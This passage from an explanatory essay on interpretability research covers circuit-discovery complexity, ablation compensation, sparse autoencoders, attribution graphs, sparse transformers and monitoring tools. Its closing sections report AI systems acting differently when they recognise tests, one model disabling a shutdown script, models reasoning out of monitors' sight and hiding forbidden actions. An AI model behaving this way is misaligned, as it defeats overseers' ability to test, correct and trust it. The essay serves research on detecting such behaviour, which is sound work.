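| Do some k parts of the input settle the answer by themselves? | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Do these particular parts settle the answer? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| If part of the input is fixed, how many ways of completing it give a yes? | Hard | Fast | Hard |

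Depth seems to make such questions harder. Barceló and colleagues showed that the first question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, provided that the weights have limited precision and a further unproven assumption holds.

However, a hard question can have an easily understood network behind it. The proof for the first question uses a well-known puzzle about choosing points so that every line between points has at least one chosen end. As an illustration, picture a map of towns and roads. Each input is 1 if a town has a guard and 0 if it doesn't. The network has one hidden neuron per road:

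ReLU(1 − guard at one end − guard at the other end)

Each road has a neuron that is 1 if the road is unguarded and 0 otherwise. The network outputs yes if all these neurons are 0. On a map with three towns joined in a triangle, it outputs no when there are no guards. One guard leaves the opposite road unguarded, and two guards cover every road, so the smallest change that produces a yes is adding two guards.

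Finding the smallest change on a large map is NP-complete, even though every neuron in the network has a clear label and one sentence describes what the network does. Similarly, one of the questions in the table is hard even for decision trees, which people usually find easy to read. Barceló and colleagues say their notion of interpretability isn't the definitive one.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies a network's parts instead of its inputs. The basic problem is to find a circuit, within given size limits, that produces the same output as the whole network for one given input. This problem is also hard, and so are many variants, including some that accept approximate answers.

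They also identified easier problems. One is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which gives the right output but contains at least one neuron that it can't do without. A simple method is to remove neurons one by one, in any order, until the output changes, then put the last one back. For a network with a million neurons, this takes at most a million runs. But the circuit may be far too big. If the first neuron removed is essential, the method stops at once and returns the entire network.

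All these proofs are about the worst case, so they show only that no fast method works for every network. Trained networks might be easier than the worst ones. Similarly, delivery companies plan good routes every day even though finding the best route is NP-hard. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation. Adolfi and colleagues also consider whether trained networks might be easier, but think the evidence so far is against it.

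The results are a reason to distrust guarantees. A researcher may find a small circuit for a behaviour, but usually can't show that it is the smallest or the only one. AI can't remove this limit by analysing networks faster, because the proofs apply to any computer program.

### More than one explanation that fits

If several circuits reproduce a behaviour, a researcher who finds one may wrongly take it for the only explanation. This can happen even in a network with four hidden neurons. The following one computes "exclusive or", which is yes if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

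h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

total = ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄

The answer is yes if the total is above 0.25.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

There are 16 ways to keep some of the neurons and remove the rest, and six of them still give the right answer for all four inputs. Two of the six have no unnecessary neurons. One keeps h₁ and h₂, and would be explained as checking whether either input is larger than the other. The other keeps h₃ and h₄, and would be explained as checking whether at least one input is on, then cancelling the answer if both are.

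The problem also occurs in small networks trained by gradient descent on logic functions. Exhaustive searches of these networks find several circuits for the same behaviour, and several ways to interpret each circuit. In a stricter test, a researcher copies activations from one run of the network into another and checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. More than one algorithm can still pass every check, and a single algorithm can pass in several places in the same network.

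This problem affects language models as well as toy networks. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls it perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits, because researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour of a model, depending on how they do the analysis. The paper calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

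One response is to test the explanations on more inputs. In the four-neuron network, setting both inputs to 0.5 shows a difference between the two explanations. The circuit with h₁ and h₂ has a total of 0 and outputs no, while the one with h₃ and h₄ has a total of 0.5 and outputs yes. The full network outputs yes, so the first explanation is wrong for this input. The choice of explanation matters because two explanations that match on every tested input can lead to opposite predictions about a new one.

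Another response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. If the aim is to predict or control a network, two accounts that work equally well are both useful, just as an engineer can describe the same circuit board in terms of voltages or logic. This fits the definition of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues adopt. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to know which method the network really uses, and in the four-neuron network the answer is both at once.

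### Networks that make up for missing parts

Duplicated mechanisms also interfere with ablation, a standard way to find out what a part of a network does. Researchers switch off the part and see what changes. An important part can look unimportant if another part takes over when it is switched off.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a language model from Google DeepMind with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball), and measured each layer's importance in two ways:

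- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred next token. It can be calculated from the final set of weights.
- The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer's output is replaced by its output for another prompt. McGrath and colleagues repeated this with 15 other prompts, because single replacements gave noisy results.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should normally be at least as large, because the missing output would also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

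In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more than usual. McGrath and colleagues named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. So if a layer directly adds 3 points, removing it may lower the score by only 0.9.

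Earlier researchers had seen this kind of backup in GPT-2 and suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would favour networks with spares. But the DeepMind model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would have a similar effect, though they call this conjecture.

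They also use a toy model to show how misleading ablation can be. Suppose a component outputs 5, and the network adds a second component's output to it:

| Second component | Total, intact | Total after removing the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Backup: outputs 0, or 5 if the first is missing | 5 | 5 |
| Eraser: outputs minus whatever the first does | 0 | 0 |

Removing the first component doesn't change the result in either case, even though the component was producing the whole result when there was a backup and contributing nothing to it when there was an eraser.

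Something like the eraser is common even when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two contributions, which is 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if exactly opposite. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the cosine averaged about −0.2, and for some pairs of layers it was as low as −0.4. If both contributions have the same length, −0.2 means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first one wrote.

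The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. It was also missing early in training and grew stronger later. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so not every transformer needs it.

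They suggest that each layer produces candidate features and the next layer discards the unsuitable ones. If so, a researcher who finds a feature in one layer's output can't assume that the model uses it.

Ablation is still useful. Compensation was usually incomplete in McGrath and colleagues' experiments, so removing an important part still tended to have a measurable effect. Researchers can also compare direct and total effects, check what changes in later layers, or remove a part together with its suspected backup. Removing parts together adds a lot of work, because a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three, compared with 1,000 single ablations.

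### Concepts that people don't have

Even a perfectly isolated part of a network may not correspond to anything people have a word for. Chess is a good test of this because the best programs are far stronger than any person. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself rather than from human games.

Much of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar to chess players. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations, although none of those concepts were in the network at the start. But grandmasters can still learn from AlphaZero, so not all of its knowledge is familiar.

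Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses but people may not know. They searched its activations for directions associated with its plans and kept only those that passed two tests. A concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and it had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system could learn it from examples and use it to choose better moves.

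They then recruited four grandmasters, all among the strongest players in the world, and taught each of them three or four concepts in three phases:

1. The grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. A solution was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's calculations, but with no explanation in words.
3. The grandmaster tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

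| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the number of puzzles was small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per phase for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 afterwards. There was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and the later puzzles may have been easier. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on the same concept afterwards. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

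In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move, which made it possible to give up the queen several moves later for a lasting advantage in position. Human players know both ideas, but AlphaZero combined them in a new way. The grandmaster who studied the puzzle could follow the combination after seeing it. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero applies them more freely.

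So at least some of what a superhuman system has learned is new to experts, and they can still learn it. The study can't show how much they couldn't learn, because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that passed a test of whether they could be taught. They also looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations. Experts may also learn to find good moves without being able to explain them.

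That difference matters more in science. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, in which the physicist Mario Krenn predicts that computers will probably soon find solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" because he sees the whole goal of physics as understanding things from first principles. Unlike chess players, who can be content with winning, physicists must be able to explain their methods to colleagues, and physics has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles to learn from.

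Krenn thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable parts. This would work for a solution like AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, where each step makes sense to an expert and only the combination is new. It would not help much with a solution that has no parts simple enough to explain separately.

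## How much of a working model has research explained?

Nobody has fully explained a language model that people use for real work. Researchers have explained a few toy networks almost completely, such as one that learned to add hours on a clock. They have traced particular behaviours in large models, usually on one prompt at a time, and found millions of internal features, but they haven't worked out how most of those features interact.

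There is no agreed percentage for how much of a model this explains. One common measure lets the explanation stand in for the part it describes. A researcher replaces a layer's activations with a version rebuilt from the explanation, runs the model on ordinary text and calculates

share recovered = (loss with part removed − loss with stand-in) / (loss with part removed − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2, removing the layer's activations raises it to 10, and replacing them with the stand-in gives 2.4. The stand-in then recovers 7.6 of the 8 points of added loss, a share of 95%. Even so, a loss of 2.4 instead of 2 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5% to 9.1%, which is a large drop for a language model. The share also depends on how much damage the removal does. If removal raised the loss only to 4, the same stand-in would score 80%.

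### Sparse autoencoders step by step

For several years, the main tool for finding features in language models was the sparse autoencoder, which also found the missing curve detectors in InceptionV1. (Cammarata argues that researchers can skip this tool and study neurons directly.) It takes the model's activations at one token, a list of numbers x, and processes them in three steps:

1. Encode. It computes one number for each entry in its dictionary, f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁). The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has numbers.
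2. Keep few entries active. Training pushes most of the numbers in f to zero, or the program keeps only the largest few and sets the rest to zero.
3. Decode. It rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Each column of W₂ is one entry's direction, so x̂ is a sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed offset.

In the standard version, training adjusts the weights to minimise

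loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Olshausen and Field's objective for image patches has the same two parts, a reconstruction error and a penalty on active entries. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders directly to that work.

An autoencoder can recover the active feature in the three-feature toy model from the discussion of superposition. When only the second feature was active, the model's two hidden numbers were −0.5 and 0.87. From these, an autoencoder with the toy model's three directions as its encoder weights, and no biases, computes −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU changes these to 0, 1 and 0, so only the entry for the second feature is active. The decoder then turns these three numbers back into −0.5 and 0.87.

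In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance, so the autoencoder has to learn them. Its entries also come without labels, so people or language models have to add them, as they do for neurons.

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes a dictionary with 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers tested its coverage on facts the model clearly knew. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them.

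### What gets lost in the reconstruction

Some of the error comes from the penalty itself. Suppose x is exactly one of the dictionary's directions, with length 1, and the autoencoder gives that entry a strength of c. The loss is

(1 − c)² + λc

which is smallest at c = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best strength is 0.9, so training makes the reconstruction 10% too weak even when the dictionary is perfect. Keeping a fixed number of entries instead of using a penalty avoids this, but then any features beyond that number disappear.

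The lost performance can be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI, describes a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. When the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

Barez and colleagues list several other problems. Some entries never activate, some duplicate others, and retraining from a different random start gives a partly different dictionary. Another problem, called absorption, is harder to notice. An entry might seem to detect words that begin with S, but stay at zero for "snake" because a separate "snake" entry already includes that information. Someone who trusted the first entry's label would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the S.

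Méloux and colleagues' warning about untrained networks also applies to sparse autoencoders. They recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues write that progress was slow because the team measured reconstruction error and sparsity, and nobody knew how low the error had to be for the tool to be useful. The team learned more from practical tasks.

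*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, a research team's March 2025 report, describes tests on detecting harmful intent in prompts. The team expected sparse autoencoders to produce classifiers that cope better with unfamiliar data. A simple classifier trained on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts missing from its training data. A classifier that used about 20 dictionary entries from a sparse autoencoder did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team also had poor results with unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

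They therefore made this research a lower priority, though they still recommend sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for. Researchers have used the method to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place, and it helped them extract a hidden goal. But someone who already knows what to look for would usually do better to collect examples of it. Others have continued to develop the method, and in June Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a version called the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.

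### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists features but doesn't show how the model computes one from another. A transcoder partly shows this. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output using a few active features from a large set, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds its own input. The transcoder can therefore serve as a readable substitute for the layer's computation. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders.

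In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer version to draw what they call attribution graphs. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which works roughly like this:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record which transcoder features are active.
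2. For each layer, record the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as an "error node". The adjusted model then gives exactly the same answer as the original on this prompt.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, so that each head keeps reading from the same tokens in the same proportions.
4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature on every later feature and on the output. With the attention patterns and a few scaling factors frozen, this is the feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. An activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 give a link of strength 2.
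5. Remove weak features and links, and group features with similar meanings.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper, applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model is prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas and outputs "Austin". In the graph, the word "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that raise the scores of capital cities. Both groups activate features that raise the score of "Austin". The graph also has a weaker direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

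The model might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, so the researchers tested the middle step. They replaced the Texas features with California features taken from another prompt, and the answer became "Sacramento". Features for Georgia gave "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople". These results are hard to explain unless the model uses the state to find the capital.

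Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, summarises ten such investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including studies of planning and of how the model avoids making things up. But the researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even the successful examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

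There are three main reasons to be careful with these graphs. The first is that they leave out parts of the model's computation. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". Later work has made some progress on this. The graphs also contain error nodes, which correct for the transcoder's mistakes but are themselves unexplained. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes the local replacement model, which includes these corrections, from the full one, which relies on the transcoder alone. In Anthropic's tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the full replacement predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

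The transcoder can also reach the same output in fewer steps than the model uses. Suppose an early layer turns Dallas into Texas and a later layer turns Texas into Austin. A faithful transcoder needs an active feature for each step. A cross-layer transcoder could instead use a single early feature that responds to Dallas, writes "Texas" to the early layer's output and writes "Austin" straight to the later layer's output. The outputs are identical, and the penalty is smaller because only one feature is active. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose computation was known. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. Swapping Texas for California in the original model guards against this error,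 because the swap would have no effect if the model skipped the middle step.

Finally, each graph describes only one prompt. Its links depend on the activations and attention patterns for that prompt, so a graph for a prompt about Dallas doesn't show what the model does with one about Houston. A complete account would need general rules. The weights between features apply to every prompt, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, call them quite noisy.

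### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid these problems by training models to be easier to read. They trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which made it hard for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

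To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 when everything outside it was frozen at its average activation. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

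The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. (A node here is a neuron, or a single number that a layer reads from or writes to.) Two neurons in the first MLP layer do most of the work:

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Double quotation mark | positive | positive |
| Single quotation mark | positive | negative |

A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening quotation mark, then copies its type to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one. This task uses nine of the main components' 41 connections to the rest of the network. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

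Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It doesn't count brackets exactly. Instead, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. To see what this implies, suppose the threshold is 0.07:

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
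| Simple list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket |
| List inside a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets |
| Longer list inside a list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Simple list after a stray bracket | 2 | 21 | 0.095 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tested for both predicted mistakes and found them. The model failed on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability, and it also failed when a comment contained an unmatched bracket. I find this the most convincing result in the paper, because the explanation predicted errors that the researchers had not built into the tasks.

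However, the researchers chose the three circuits they explained by hand because those looked simple, and each took about a day. The simplified diagram of the bracket circuit shows 4 connections, but the channels involved have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

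Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so matching a dense model that cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Widening a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made it both more capable and more readable, but the researchers had trouble scaling readable models past tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the best dense ones.

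They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they edited the sparse model's activations to represent a single quote instead of a double one, and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. This method could make it possible to study one important behaviour of a large model without training a sparse model to reproduce everything it does, but so far the evidence comes from four-layer models.

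A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have individual meanings, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. Weights of zero need no explanation, so the explainable share of all weights is higher still. But one weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so explaining it on its own doesn't show what it does in every circuit.

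### Splitting the weights into components

Weight decomposition leaves the trained model alone and looks for simple parts inside its weights. The idea is to write each table of weights as a sum of simpler tables, only a few of which matter for any given input. Here is a small example:

| Original | | = | First component | | + | Second component | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | | 2 | 2 | | 1 | −1 |
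| 1 | 3 | | 2 | 2 | | −1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the original table gives (4, 4). The first component also gives (4, 4), and the second gives (0, 0). For the input (1, −1), the original table gives (2, −2), all of which comes from the second component. All four original weights affect the output for both inputs, so reading them one by one would not show that the table does two separate jobs.

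But a table can be split in many ways, and the best split depends on the data. If the only inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would be simpler to make each column its own component. So the method has to learn the components from examples.

Gao and colleagues cite two methods of this kind, both from 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition looks for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for each input. Stochastic parameter decomposition uses only components like the two above, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. It learns to predict which components are needed for each input, then tests the prediction by turning the others down by random amounts. If the output stays the same, those components probably weren't needed.

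Decomposing a network's weights has an advantage over sparse autoencoders, which describe what passes between layers but not the computation that produces it. Each component is part of that computation. The components add up to the original weights, so nothing is left over, though someone still has to work out what each component does. Both papers tested their methods on toy networks with known answers. Later work, which I mentioned when discussing superposition, applied decomposition to a transformer's MLP layers. I know of no decomposition of a large commercial model.

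### What outsiders can check

Anyone can download AlexNet's weights and redraw its first layer. Claims about deeper layers are much harder to check, and checking them depends on what researchers release.

The main collections for image networks are now archives. The online journal Distill published the original InceptionV1 articles with interactive diagrams and, often, code that readers could run. It stopped publishing in 2021, but the articles remain available. OpenAI Microscope, launched in 2020, collected generated images and strongly activating photographs for the neurons of AlexNet, InceptionV1 and several other networks. Its newest networks date from about 2021, so it doesn't cover modern designs. InceptionV1's weights are public, so Gorton could re-examine its curve detectors years later.

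For language models, there are more resources and researchers still add to them:

- Gemma Scope, released by Google DeepMind in 2024, contains over 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller ones. Training these is expensive, so most academics could not have produced them. Google DeepMind released a second collection, for Gemma 3, in December 2025.
- TransformerLens is a code library for experiments on a model's internal activations. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that a researcher can use it to save, change, remove or replace activations while the model runs. Nanda originally developed it.
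- PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page offers code that draws attribution graphs and lets the user change features and watch the output. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote the library. It first supported small Gemma and Llama models, and now also supports Qwen3-4B.
- Neuronpedia lets people explore features and attribution graphs in a web browser, without writing code. It is still active. In October 2026, for example, it hosted a new demonstration for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters.
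- OpenAI released the weights of its sparse transformers, the circuits it found in them and the code for displaying them, so a reader can look at all nine connections in the quotation-mark circuit.

These resources let outsiders check a method more often than a particular result. They can repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2, but not on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic hasn't released that model's weights. If Gemma behaved differently, either the method or the model could be responsible.

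### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Smith and colleagues write that Google DeepMind turned away from complete reverse-engineering in 2025 partly because they were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including their own. Reconstruction errors showed "no signs of going away", and ablation gave unclear results because networks can compensate for missing parts. Most methods also worked poorly on the behaviour the researchers now cared about, such as long chains of reasoning by models that use tools. They did not rule out full reverse-engineering, but called it one bet among several.

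Some interpretability researchers now start from a practical problem and try the simplest method first. In one of their examples, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. The best version of this direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

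In another case, the simplest method was to read the model's written reasoning, without looking inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems, which could have been a sign of self-preservation. Its reasoning showed confusion about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

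One commenter on the post objected that this kind of planning steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it thinks that too many already do, and that researchers still need a practical test to show whether an insight is real.

Lindsey attributes Anthropic's similar shift in December 2026 partly to the difficulty of fully explaining a model's mechanisms. Changes in the models are another reason for the new priorities. People often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI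 systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

Translating activations into text has proved easier for this work than mapping every mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which starts with two copies of the language model. One learns to describe an activation vector in words, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from those words. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The method has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of text in place of the list of active entries.

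The training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which an innocent phrase stands for something else. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. They also released code and trained versions for popular open models.

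The Jacobian lens, a simpler tool, estimates how small changes to the activations in a middle layer would change the model's later output. It averages these estimates over many examples and uses the result to list the words that an activation makes more likely. Some examples give very noisy estimates, which distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activations, fitted a separate lens to each group and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor results. This revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original lens did.

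A list of words or a short description doesn't show which weights produced the activation, so these tools explain less about a model's mechanisms than a circuit does. But they give an investigator a readable output for any activation within seconds. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
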